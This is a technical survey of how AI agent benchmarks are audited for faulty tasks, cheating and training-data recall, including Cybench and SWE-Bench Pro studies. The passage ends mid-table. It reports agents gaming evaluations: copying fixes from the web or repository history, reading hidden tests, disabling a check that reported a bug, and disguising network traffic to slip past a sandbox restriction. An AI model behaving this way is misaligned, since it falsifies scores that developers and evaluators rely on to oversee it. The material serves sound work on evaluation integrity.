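An agent first downloads the benchmark's code and data and records each task in a standard format, with the instruction, the reference answer, the location of the tests and notes on how the grading works. This format lets the same auditor handle both a container full of code and a list of exam questions. A second agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code scaffold, opens the files and looks for faults in the instruction, the environment or the grading. For each fault, it reports the severity, the files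 that support the claim and a suggested repair. This cost about $0.60 per task.

The auditor sets a fault's severity by imagining five experienced developers who are given only the instruction and judging whether most of them would write a solution that the tests accept. A fault is minor if they could do so after some investigation, and major if they would have to guess. By this standard, 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks had a major fault and another 15.1% had only minor ones. The share with a major fault was 14.1% for coding benchmarks and 20.6% for benchmarks of agents and tool use.

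Imagining how five competent developers would solve a task is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions. The auditor's instructions also mention tests that accept wrong solutions, but the thought experiment is less likely to expose these because competent developers would rarely submit a wrong solution. On SWE-bench Verified, the file-only audit flagged 57 of 500 tasks for any reason. SWE-ABS's generated tests rejected passing patches in 251 of the 500, though some of those rejections may be disputable.

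### Checking the auditor

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues compared the audit with repairs that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had proposed for 22 tasks without seeing it. They counted 21 separate issues among the repairs. Auto Benchmark Audit, which read trajectories as well as task files for this benchmark, had found 14 of them (67%) and partly identified another three. This is a fair test of the auditor's recall, the share of real faults it finds, but only for faults that people had already noticed.

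The team's reviewers read 56 major findings from the file-only audit and judged 73% of them correct, or 91% counting partly correct ones. If about a quarter of the findings are wrong on every benchmark, the share of tasks with a major fault is probably nearer 20% than the audit's 25.7%, not counting faults the auditor missed. The reviewers also saw an argument for each finding, and the changed labels in the test of Microsoft's verifier suggest that such arguments can sway people.

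Reading trajectories helped the auditor find major faults, raising the share of tasks it rated as having one by an average of 8.5 percentage points across eight benchmarks. The reviewers judged 23 of 25 such findings on SWE-bench Verified correct. Only about half of the tasks that received this rating with trajectories had also received it from the files alone.

Other task auditors also miss issues. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested its auditor, *BenchGuard*, on 50 biology tasks from BixBench with 24 known issues. With Gemini 3.0 Flash, it reported 114 findings but missed more than half of the known issues. Pooling the findings of five models raised recall to 83%, but left a much longer list for someone to check.

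### The leak in fix-git

An independent auditor of Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instruction, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate from 1 to 5 how well the tests covered the task. The benchmark's developers had already spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and had an agent try to cheat on it.

Claude rated 15 of the 89 tasks at 3 or lower. The auditor checked all 15 by hand, confirmed ten, rejected two and felt unqualified to judge the other three. In one confirmed case, the reference solution broke the instructions by accepting certain malformed internet addresses, and the tests included no such addresses. In one rejected case, Claude objected that the tests for the Zork video task required only 90% accuracy, although the instruction states that threshold.

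The lowest rating went to fix-git, in which the agent has to recover lost changes to a website from a commit that no branch leads to, then merge them. The finished files were in a folder the agent could open, because the tests used them for comparison. An agent could copy them into place and pass without recovering or merging anything.

This leak is also among the 21 issues that the maintainers repaired, and is the only one of them that Wang, Bianchi and colleagues describe as enabling cheating. Auto Benchmark Audit missed it, perhaps because it checked whether tasks were fair. The fix-git task looks fair because a competent developer who reads its instruction can write a solution that the tests accept. Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, found the leak when asked whether the tests would catch an agent that had not done the work.

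### How a run audit works

Auditors first choose which runs to read. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues at the research group DebugML audited public leaderboards with a method called Meerkat. Their figure for Cybench covers successful runs, the natural choice for measuring what share of successes came from shortcuts, because a failed run cannot have inflated a score. Including failed runs shows how often agents look for a shortcut.

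Some auditors read only runs that already look suspicious. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 runs from a range of agent benchmarks, including 106 from SWE-bench Verified that they had preselected as suspicious. They found a shortcut or a scoring failure in 23 of those 106 (22%). Because of the preselection, that rate is weak evidence of how common shortcuts are on the benchmark.

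Meerkat searches across many runs at once instead of judging each one alone. This should help detect shortcuts built into a scaffold. For example, if every run of a leaderboard entry opens the same file of notes, the pattern stands out across the runs, even though any single run may look normal.

An audit's results also depend on what information the auditor has. In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old evaluation logs for cheating. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the method. Three language models each received a run's whole trajectory, its score, the intended solution, and a list of known kinds of cheating with examples. Each model then rated, from 1 to 10, its confidence that the run involved cheating, and CAISI flagged the run if the average was at least 5.

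The reviewers received the score because they struggled to tell from the trajectory whether the agent had succeeded. The intended solution mattered even more on capture-the-flag tasks, where organisers hide flags in many odd places and a legitimate solution can look like a trick to a reader who doesn't know the route. Knowing the outcome could also bias an auditor towards blaming the benchmark for failures, but Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found that the extra faults their auditor reported after reading trajectories were not concentrated in tasks the agent had failed.

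HackDetect, the system that Shao and colleagues built, shows its judge much less at a time. It first picks out short passages that might matter, such as the reading of a private file, and gives the judge one passage with the task's rules and the grading result. The judge must establish that the benchmark exposed something it shouldn't have, whether and how the agent used it, and that the result earned credit. A run doesn't count if the agent reads a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, while a run where an empty submission gets full credit does count, even though the agent did nothing deceptive.

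People then check the flags. CAISI began with model reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search, because people can discard false alarms but will never see the cases the models miss. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends having the models cite message numbers so that people can go straight to the evidence.

The count also depends on how cheating is defined. Hamin and Edelman, writing for NIST, define it as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the benchmark implements it, which an agent can do without breaking a stated rule. CAISI counted runs in which an agent crashed a server with a flood of data instead of exploiting the security hole the task specified. It also counted a run in which OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check that was reporting a bug.

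### Three figures for Cybench

Audits of Cybench runs have produced figures of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1%, each of which has been used as an estimate of how common cheating is. The largest comes from the security company Dreadnode. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench tasks under three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. The researchers discarded 23 runs of one model that had mostly stopped without trying. The 37.1% is for the runs whose instructions did not mention cheating.

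| Audit | Figure | What counted | Out of | Models with a counted case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST, November 2025 | 0.3% | Successes due to an answer found online | All runs | 2 of 11 |
| Meerkat, April 2026 | 3.4% | Successes from public write-ups or overwritten tests | 464 successful runs | 4 |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, July 2026 | 37.1% | Successes with any sign of looking for the answer | 210 successful runs | 20 of 22 |

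Part of the gap comes from the different denominators. NIST's figure is a share of all runs, most of which probably failed. If between a tenth and a fifth of them succeeded, 0.3% of runs would be 1.5% to 3% of successes, which is close to Meerkat's figure. But even as a share of runs, Dreadnode's figure is much higher. Its 78 passes with a shortcut are 15.4% of its 506 runs without a rule, about 50 times NIST's share.

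The models differ too. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* attributes three of its four cases to OpenAI's GPT-5 and the other to OpenAI's o3. Older models such as GPT-4o had none. Dreadnode mostly tested models from 2026, but more capable models did not cheat more in its runs, so ability alone is an unlikely explanation.

Internet access probably accounts for much more. CAISI's agents could reach the web, but only by writing their own commands to download a page. Dreadnode's agents had a search engine and a page reader. Agents looked for a shortcut in 167 of the runs without a rule, and 161 of those involved the web. The agent in Cursor's audit also had web access.

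Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluations may already tell agents not to cheat, which would keep those evaluations' figures low. That can't explain the NIST figure, because CAISI's old instructions for Cybench did not forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs either.

The auditors also used different criteria for counting a run as cheated. CAISI counted a run only if the cheating led directly to the solution and a person had confirmed it, and Hamin and Edelman call the result a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues judged a search by its intent. They allowed searches for a general technique but counted a search for the contest's name and a write-up as cheating, so a pass would count as cheated even if the search hadn't turned up the answer.

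They also read the runs more thoroughly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every run, a program searched for known patterns such as contest names, and the model reconsidered each case where the two disagreed. A person settled the cases that remained. They added the pattern search because the model overlooked evidence in runs of more than 100 messages, and the average run had about 111. A single model reading each run once would have missed some of these cases, which is another reason the 0.3% and 3.4% may be too low. Only rereading the same runs with all three methods could separate this effect from the others.

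### A shortcut share of 37% and a smaller inflation

In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, the models passed 41.5% of tasks, but only 26.1% without any sign of a shortcut. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating and say that it inflated scores by up to five times. The largest inflation was for GPT-5.4, which had ten passes, only two of them without any sign of a shortcut.

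This treats every task passed with a shortcut as one the agent would otherwise have failed, but their other runs show that this is wrong. When told to solve the tasks legitimately, GPT-5.4 passed 11, nine of them without a shortcut. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks without the instruction, 11 of them with a shortcut. With the instruction, it passed 20, and the audit found no shortcuts. In the runs without the instruction, it had looked up answers that it could apparently work out, or perhaps remembered from training.

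The 22 models solved 34.4% of tasks cleanly under the strictest instruction, which threatened automatic failure and listed the forbidden actions. The original figure was 41.5%, which suggests inflation of about 7 points, a little under half of the 15 points.

The estimate is rough. The team ran each combination of model, task and instruction only once, and thinks chance can shift a model's result by about four of the 23 tasks. The threat may also have discouraged honest attempts, since Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 14 passes under it. If so, the estimate overstates the inflation. It could also understate the inflation, because agents still passed 11 tasks with a shortcut under the strictest instruction. Searches of the agent's own sandbox for flags or task files rose slightly, from 15 runs to 20, while web searches for answers fell from 161 to 25.

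### How often auditors of runs are wrong

Few audits of runs have a measured error rate. CAISI had people confirm the successful cheating it reported, but gave no estimate of how many cases it missed. Kouremetis and colleagues relied on an earlier study of a similar judge instead of testing their own on labelled runs beforehand.

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect's flags with human labels on 53 runs from Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions. In 38 of these runs, the agent had copied the solution from the paper behind the question. HackDetect caught 29 of them, a recall of 76%. It also wrongly flagged two of the 12 runs in which the agent derived the answer itself, for a precision of 94%. In the other three runs, the agent answered from memory without using tools, and HackDetect flagged none of them.

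That precision depends on how common copying was in the sample. If HackDetect flagged one clean run in six everywhere and only 5% of runs contained a shortcut, fewer than one flag in five would be right. Its false alarms must be much rarer on some benchmarks, though, because it flagged none of the 820 runs from five others. It also agreed with all 21 human labels on a sample from MLS-Bench, a machine-learning benchmark. An error rate measured on one benchmark may not hold on another, and a dozen clean runs are too few to measure that rate well.

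Identifying the exact steps of a shortcut is harder than judging a whole run. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tested language models on 169 trajectories, including real ones into which the researchers had inserted a shortcut. The models had to pick out the commands that belonged to the shortcut. On average, GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of them, but only 55% of the commands it flagged were part of the shortcut. Three other strong models did about as well overall.

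### What a reader of runs cannot see

Some shortcuts look like ordinary work. Shao and colleagues built a test in which an agent had to infer which variables in a dataset cause which others. The program that generated the data happened to list causes before their effects. Relying on this order raised one solution's score from 0.018 to 0.639. The solution's code contained nothing suspicious, so only someone who also read the data generator would notice the problem.

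Wrong patches that pass weak tests look ordinary in a trajectory, so finding them requires adding tests or reading the patch closely. An answer remembered from training may leave no trace there.

Auditors also tend to find the kinds of shortcut they have in mind. CAISI's list had a catch-all category, but CAISI searched for agents reading later commits only after SWE-bench users had reported the leak. Dreadnode's audit covered web searches and probing of the sandbox but had no category for guessing the flag. CAISI had seen every model try this on at least one Cybench task, always without success.

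Outsiders can read only the trajectories that somebody has published. SWE-bench hosts them for its leaderboard entries, so users could check past runs for the repository leak once they knew about it. Company announcements often give only a score. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the documentation of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of these companies evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of the four reports checking those results for cheating.

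Anthropic reported a pass rate near 100% on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. In Dreadnode's runs without a rule, the same model passed 20 of the 23 tasks, five of them with a shortcut. Under the strictest instruction it passed 18, one of them with a shortcut. The two evaluations may have differed in scaffold, time limit and number of attempts, so Dreadnode's results do not show that Anthropic's figure was inflated. Anthropic's trajectories would show how many of its passes involved a search for the answer.

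## How much scores fall when the shortcut is closed

An audit of runs shows what share used a shortcut. To measure how much the shortcut inflates the score, the evaluator runs the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks twice, once in the usual environment and once with the leak closed, and compares the scores.

On benchmarks built from public repositories, closing the leak means removing later commits from the container and restricting network access. The agent must still have the project's dependencies, and the original history must stay because some tests need it. The instructions, time limit and grader should stay the same, or the difference in scores will partly reflect those changes.

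### Cursor's study

Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor combined an audit of runs with sealed re-runs. An auditing agent read all 731 trajectories that Claude Opus 4.8 produced on the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks at its highest effort setting. The auditor saw the problem statement and the full trajectory but not whether the run passed, so a pass could not make a run look more suspicious.

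In 63% of the successful runs, the auditor concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. About 417 trajectories (57%) included a web lookup, but only about 401 passes involved any retrieval, so some agents found the fix and still failed. A few agents found more than the fix. One found a web page that reproduced the benchmark's hidden tests and reference patch, and another obtained the hidden tests and wrote the expected error message into its code.

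For the re-runs, Cursor built a stricter harness. It replaces the repository's history with a single commit before the agent starts and restores the original only for grading. It also blocks network access except to a list of package registries, so the agent can still install libraries.

| Benchmark | Model | Usual harness | Strict harness | Fall in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
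| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | not given | not given | under 1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5, which is Cursor's own model and competes with Claude, had the largest drop on SWE-Bench Pro, so Cursor is unlikely to have arranged the test to flatter it. Opus 4.8's lead over Composer grew from 12.4 points to 19.0 in the strict harness. But Cursor has another interest in the result, because Jain recommends benchmarks built from private repositories and gives Cursor's CursorBench as an example.

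Jain reports SWE-bench Multilingual scores for 18 combinations of model and effort setting, and all 18 fell in the strict harness, by between 0.3 and 9.1 points. Some of the smaller falls could be chance, but chance would also have produced some rises. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at its highest effort setting and about 4 to 5 points at its three lowest. Raising its effort from medium to the maximum seemed to add 9.3 points in the usual harness, but added only 4.2 in the strict one. The falls also differ between successive versions of a model, which affects how much of the apparent progress is real.

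These gaps don't apply directly to other evaluations. Jain notes that the size of the gaps and the number of attempts to cheat depend on the instructions, and that attempts increased when Cursor told the model not to stop working. Cursor's containers were also built before the SWE-bench team fixed the history leak, so some of the copying would no longer be possible in newer containers.

### Three-quarters of the copied passes

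Cursor's figures are enough to estimate how many of the copied tasks Opus 4.8 could have solved by itself:

1. A score of 87.1% on 731 tasks is about 637 passes.
2. The auditor found retrieval in 63% of them, or about 401, which leaves 236 passes without it.
3. A score of 73.0% in the strict harness is about 534 passes, which is 103 fewer.
4. If all 103 lost passes were copied ones, the agent solved the other 298 copied tasks without the leak, or about 74% of the 401.

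This estimate assumes that only the leak changed the results, but scores also vary from run to run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten reruns of an unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified gave scores that spread by 2.2 to 6.0 points, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points. If Cursor's scores vary by a similar amount, the true fall could plausibly be between 10 and 18 points. A 10-point fall would mean that Opus 4.8 could solve 82% of the copied tasks by itself, and an 18-point fall would mean 67%.

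The calculation also assumes that the strict harness doesn't cause honest runs to fail. Cursor's version hides the project's earlier history, which engineers often consult, and blocks online documentation. If these restrictions caused 20 honest runs to fail, copying would explain only 83 of the lost passes and the share would rise to 79%. Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, which suggests that they do little harm, but a model that relies more on documentation could lose more.

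A language model flagged which passes were copied, and Jain gives no error rate for it. If it wrongly flagged 50 runs in which the agent worked out the fix itself, the share would be about 71%.

The SWE-Bench Pro V2 paper provides a check on Cursor's figure. After Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the frontier model still passed 237 of its 351 copied tasks, or 68%, which is a little lower. But chance affects the two figures differently. Cursor's compares total scores, in which lucky and unlucky results largely cancel out. The 68% covers only tasks that the model had already passed, so bad luck on the rerun lowers it and good luck on other tasks can't raise it. If one honest pass in ten failed on a rerun, the model could solve about 75% of the copied tasks without copying.

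The 68% could also be too high, because Dan and colleagues blocked only GitHub for this comparison, and some of the 237 passes may have relied on another site. IQuest-Coder-V1's corrected score on SWE-bench Verified implied that the model could solve about three-quarters of the tasks whose solutions it had copied, but that estimate is rougher than the other two.

### One model, two very different falls

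Cursor's engineers found the least copying in Opus 4.6, while a team at Amazon's cloud division found much more. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran 13 proprietary models on SWE-Bench Pro five times each in the public containers and again in cleaned ones. They switched off internet access in both cases, so the comparison measures only the effect of the history leak. Their cleaned containers kept the history up to the task's starting point, so they were less likely to hurt honest work than Cursor's harness.

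In the cleaned containers, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 6.9 points, from 57.5% to 50.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 3.7 points and GPT-5.4 by 3.3. The other ten models changed by about a point or less, and two Gemini models scored slightly higher. Each score is an average of five runs with a margin of error of about 1.6 points, so the changes for those ten could be due to chance.

Cursor had measured a fall of less than one point for Opus 4.6, even though it closed the web as well as the history. The scaffolds and instructions were different, and Gupta and colleagues showed with four openly available Qwen models that instructions alone can have a large effect. They added an instruction to read each file's history before editing it and to search every branch for each name in the bug report. With this instruction, Qwen3.6 27B scored 17.1 points more in the public containers than in the cleaned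 ones, compared with 1.7 points more without it.

Some of the 17 points may be legitimate, because reading old commits also helps an agent understand code. However, the team found that in 23% of tasks, Qwen3.6 27B displayed the commit containing the reference patch and then passed. An agent following this instruction can find the fix without trying to cheat, because the search includes commits made after the task's starting point.

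Gupta and colleagues also provide enough data to repeat the calculation for Opus 4.8 on these models. The table shows the cases where copied passes made up at least ten points of the score.

| Model | Copied passes, in points | Fall when the leak was closed, in points | Copied tasks solved without the leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Cursor's study | 54.9 | 14.1 | 74% |
| Unnamed frontier model, Dan and colleagues | 48.0 | 15.6 | 68% |
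| Qwen3.5 27B, told to read the history | 11.8 | 7.8 | 34% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, told to read the history | 23.1 | 17.1 | 26% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next, told to read the history | 27.6 | 21.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-Coder Next, usual instructions | 18.1 | 14.4 | 21% |

The same amount of copying inflates a weaker model's score much more, because the model can solve fewer of the copied tasks itself. Qwen3-Coder Next had a third as many copied passes as Opus 4.8 but lost slightly more points when the shortcut was closed.

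Opus 4.8 solved 73% of all tasks in Cursor's strict harness and about 74% of the tasks whose fixes it had copied, so it seems to have looked up fixes whether or not it needed them. Qwen3-Coder Next solved 43% of all tasks in the cleaned containers but only 21% of those whose fixes it had copied, which suggests that copying helped it mostly on tasks that were too hard for it. But the count of copied passes for the Qwen models covers only some kinds of copying, and a fuller count would raise the 21%.

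The rate of copying also varies between evaluations. When Liu and Han gave DeepSeek and Qwen models web access on SWE-bench Verified, the agents fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and repeated the experiment offline. Dan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 contacted a code-hosting site in only 32 of 642 runs with an open network, and downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of them. Opus 5 is newer than Opus 4.8, so stronger models do not necessarily copy more.

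### Sealed scores without an open one

Some evaluators close the leak from the start and publish only the resulting score. For example, in its own runs of SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI blocks network access and removes all history after the date of the original issue (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*).

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit research organisation, does the same for SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes repaired containers that hide the original history during the run and block five GitHub addresses. CAIS compared its results with the scores that developers had reported:

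| Model | CAIS, Terminus-2 scaffold | CAIS, Codex scaffold | Developer's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not given | 53.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not given | 51.6% |

The three-point difference between OpenAI's figure for GPT-5.4 and CAIS's result in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, is not clear evidence of inflation. The two evaluations may also have used different hardware and time limits, and a difference of this size could be chance. The scaffold affected these results more than the leak did. GPT-5.4 mini gained 12.4 points from a change of scaffold, with the same repairs in both runs.

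Opus 4.6 scored higher with CAIS's restrictions than in Anthropic's own report, and six points higher than in Amazon's cleaned containers. These differences don't measure inflation, because that would require running the same set-up with the shortcut open and with it closed. CAIS's results are still useful as scores with fewer false passes.

### When closing the leak removes honest help

An agent can usually complete a coding task without the web, but a research agent needs it because it answers questions by searching for and reading web pages. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested research agents on medical questions whose answers often appear on exam-preparation sites and in public copies of the benchmarks.

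On 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research agent answered 24.8% correctly with web search and 15.4% without it. This 9.4-point drop overestimates the inflation, because removing search took away ordinary medical information as well as leaked answers.

The team instead put the inflation at up to 4%, which matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the questions for which its searches never turned up a benchmark-related site. This estimate is fair only if the questions with and without such sites are equally difficult. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, the agent scored lower overall (87.3%) than on the questions without benchmark-related sites (90.2%), even though it could find leaked answers for nearly a quarter of the questions. Agents probably search longer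 on hard questions and so come across more of these sites, which hides the benefit of the leaked answers.

A better test would leave search on and block only the pages that contain the benchmark's questions. But this requires finding all those pages, and copies of popular exam questions are spread over many sites.

### Five large gaps

Shao and colleagues measure inflation in individual cases by subtracting the score without the shortcut from the score with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gaps in their five paired cases range from 0.447 to 1.00, far larger than any fall described above in the score for a whole benchmark.

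- The gap of 1.00 comes from WildClawBench, in which an agent had to summarise a book chapter. It read the chapter and stopped without writing anything, and the grader gave the empty submission full marks. After Shao and colleagues added a check for valid submissions, it scored zero.
- Two gaps come from the developers of EdgeBench, a benchmark in which agents can submit repeatedly. In one task, an agent used the error reported for each submission to reconstruct the hidden answers over more than 400 attempts, for a gap of 0.835. A loophole in the grading of another task gave a gap of 0.859.
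- The gap of 0.621 comes from the test that Shao and colleagues built, in which the data listed causes before their effects.
- The gap of 0.447 comes from Frontier Science. Runs whose answers closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850, and the other runs averaged 0.403.

These cases show how much a shortcut can raise the score on a task where it works, but not how much it raises a benchmark's overall score. The researchers could calculate a gap only where they already knew of a flaw and had a score without it, and they do not present the gaps as averages. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, a gap of 1.00 on a single task would raise the total by one point.

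The Frontier Science figure is also weaker than the others. Shao and colleagues call it a comparison on the same tasks without access to the source, but 0.447 is exactly the difference between the runs that copied the source and the runs that didn't. Those runs may also differ in other ways, such as how long the agent kept working, so copying may not account for the whole gap.

### What each measure bounds

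Counting every flagged pass as a failure gives a low estimate of what an agent can do. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) describes such a rule. Where the researchers could not fully block an agent's access to the repository history, they changed a successful run to a failure if its log contained either of two common commands for reading that history. Engineers use the same commands to look at old commits, so the rule can penalise an agent that never saw the fix.

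If all 401 retrieved passes in Cursor's study were counted as failures, Opus 4.8 would have 236 passes out of 731, or 32%. The apparent inflation would be 55 points, almost four times the 14 points found in the re-run.

This method overstates inflation only if the audit finds most of the copying. Gupta and colleagues counted a pass as copied only if the agent had displayed the commit containing the reference patch. Opus 4.6 had such passes on 4.7% of tasks, but its score fell by 6.9 points when they removed the later history. Their count missed agents that learned about the fix from a neighbouring commit, a comparison between branches or a commit message.

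A sealed re-run still counts a copied answer as genuine if the agent can reach one. Cursor left package registries open, where a newer release of the project may already contain the fix. CAIS moved the original history to a hidden folder instead of deleting it, which might not stop an agent that searches the whole disk, and CAIS warns that its repairs may not be comprehensive. Agents also try to get around the restrictions. In one of Dan and colleagues' runs, Gemini could reach only the model's own address and disguised a request to a Go library server as traffic to that address, but the harness refused the request.

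Even careful cleaning of a repository can leave leaks. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026), a study of a search index for coding agents, deleted the fix and everything after it from each repository and cancelled any run in which a later commit remained. An audit of 386 trajectories still found five in which the agent had read a commit from before the fix that changed a file the reference patch also changes. The researchers counted these as leaks but couldn't remove the commits without changing the task. A stricter rule would be hard to defend, since a human developer would have had the same commits.

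The two methods suggest that Opus 4.8 can solve between 32% and 73% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks without retrieving the fix, assuming Cursor's auditor caught nearly all the copying and the strict harness did little harm to honest work. The 73% figure could still be too high even if blocking the network and deleting the history stopped all retrieval, because the re-run would count a fix the model remembered from training as a solved task.

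## Copying during the run or remembering from training

An agent can find a fix during the run (retrieval), or its model can reproduce a fix from its training data (recall). Sealing the environment stops retrieval but not recall, because the model learned the fix before the run started. Removing recall from a score requires new tasks whose solutions were not public when the developer collected the training data.

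A trajectory records when an agent looks up a fix, but a fix remembered from training appears in the patch with no record of its source, so researchers have had to test for recall in other ways.

### What models can recite

OpenAI first suspected recall when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that it considered almost impossible. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django, in which the hidden tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the bug report doesn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and it was in fact added in 4.1. Remembering Django's later development helped the model pass a test that an agent without this memory would probably have failed.

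OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's description, reference patch and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. Another judge checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the published examples.

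All three models remembered something, but the examples are not equally convincing:

- GPT-5.2 received a task's number and part of its description, which said that a Django login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced the condition in the reference patch. Most programmers would have thought of checking the username, but the condition also checks the password, which the hint did not mention.
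- Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind an astropy fix and quoted a comment word for word. However, the fix only deletes lines, so everything that Opus quoted was already in the project's code before the fix. The example shows that the model had memorised that part of the file, which is useful for locating the bug, but not that it had seen the fix.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's number. It described the bug, which lets a username end in a line break, and gave the corrected pattern and the exact line numbers of the change. This is the strongest of the three, because the number reveals nothing about the bug.

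OpenAI published examples but no estimate of how many tasks the models remembered. Because the questioner has the answer and 15 attempts, it may also bring out memories that would not affect an ordinary run. The same procedure found fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model could recite a complete reference patch.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang et al., 2026) estimates how often models remember SWE-bench Verified tasks from training. Human experts revealed each bug report to a model piece by piece, without any code, and looked for correct details that they had not yet supplied. Every model tested gave such details on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The lower figure is the better guide to recall of fixes, because the 65% includes tasks where the model only named the right file or function. Someone who knows Django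 well can often do that for a bug they have never heard of.

### Finding the file without the code

Before an agent can fix a bug, it has to find the file that contains it. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find that file from the bug report alone. They compared the results on SWE-bench Verified with those on two other collections of bugs from popular Python projects: BeetleBox (500 bugs from five projects) and SWE-rebench, which regularly adds recent tasks.

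| Tasks | Named every file in the fix (3.5 / 3.7) | Named at least one (3.5 / 3.7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 65% / 63% | 73% / 71% |
| BeetleBox | 12% / 12% | 43% / 45% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17% / 19% | 35% / 39% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12% / 8% | 34% / 30% |

The gap in the first column may be partly due to the size of the fixes. Naming every file is much harder when a fix changes five files than when it changes one, and Prathifkumar and colleagues do not report how many files the fixes change. But larger fixes make it easier to name at least one file, and SWE-bench Verified still leads by at least 26 points on that measure.

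The models may simply know the SWE-bench projects well. When the prompt also listed the project's files, Claude 3.5 Sonnet named at least one correct file for 87% of the January 2025 tasks and 84% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. A model that has learned how Django is organised can use that knowledge on new Django bugs, which is a real but narrow skill.

To separate knowledge of a project from knowledge of a task, researchers need new tasks from the same projects. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) collected 217 such tasks, most created after the original SWE-bench, and gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a similar test. A model passed if the one file it named was among those in the reference patch. The averages below are calculated from the paper's chart.

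| Tasks | Average of ten models | OpenAI o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 67.0% | 76% |
| 200 other tasks from the original SWE-bench | 63.5% | 69% |
| 217 newer tasks from the same projects | 50.0% | 59% |
| 245 tasks from seven other popular projects | 50.4% | 55% |

The models did no better on newer tasks from the SWE-bench projects than on tasks from other projects, so on these figures, knowing the projects gave them no advantage. They did better only on the older tasks. The clear bug reports that OpenAI selected for SWE-bench Verified are unlikely to explain this, since the models did almost as well on the other 200 tasks from the original benchmark.

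Liang and colleagues read their results differently and conclude that the models are also biased toward the 12 SWE-bench projects. Their text gives 50% to 68% for the newer tasks, but their chart shows 43% to 59%. If the text is right, some of the advantage comes from the projects.

The researchers also gave eight of the models only the code just before each changed passage and asked them to continue it. The share of tasks on which a model exactly reproduced at least one passage of the human fix ranged from 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus). These figures are less reliable than the comparison of files because a short passage can be easy to guess and they did not repeat this test on newer tasks.

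None of these tests measures how much scores are inflated, because a model that can name the right file, or even recite a fix, might have solved the task anyway.

### Four scores instead of one

An evaluator can measure retrieval and recall separately by running the same agent on old and new tasks, each in an open and a sealed environment. Old tasks are those that were public before the model's training data was collected. New tasks are written afterwards and have solutions that nobody has published. In an invented example with 200 tasks of each kind, the agent gets these scores:

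| | Old tasks | New tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
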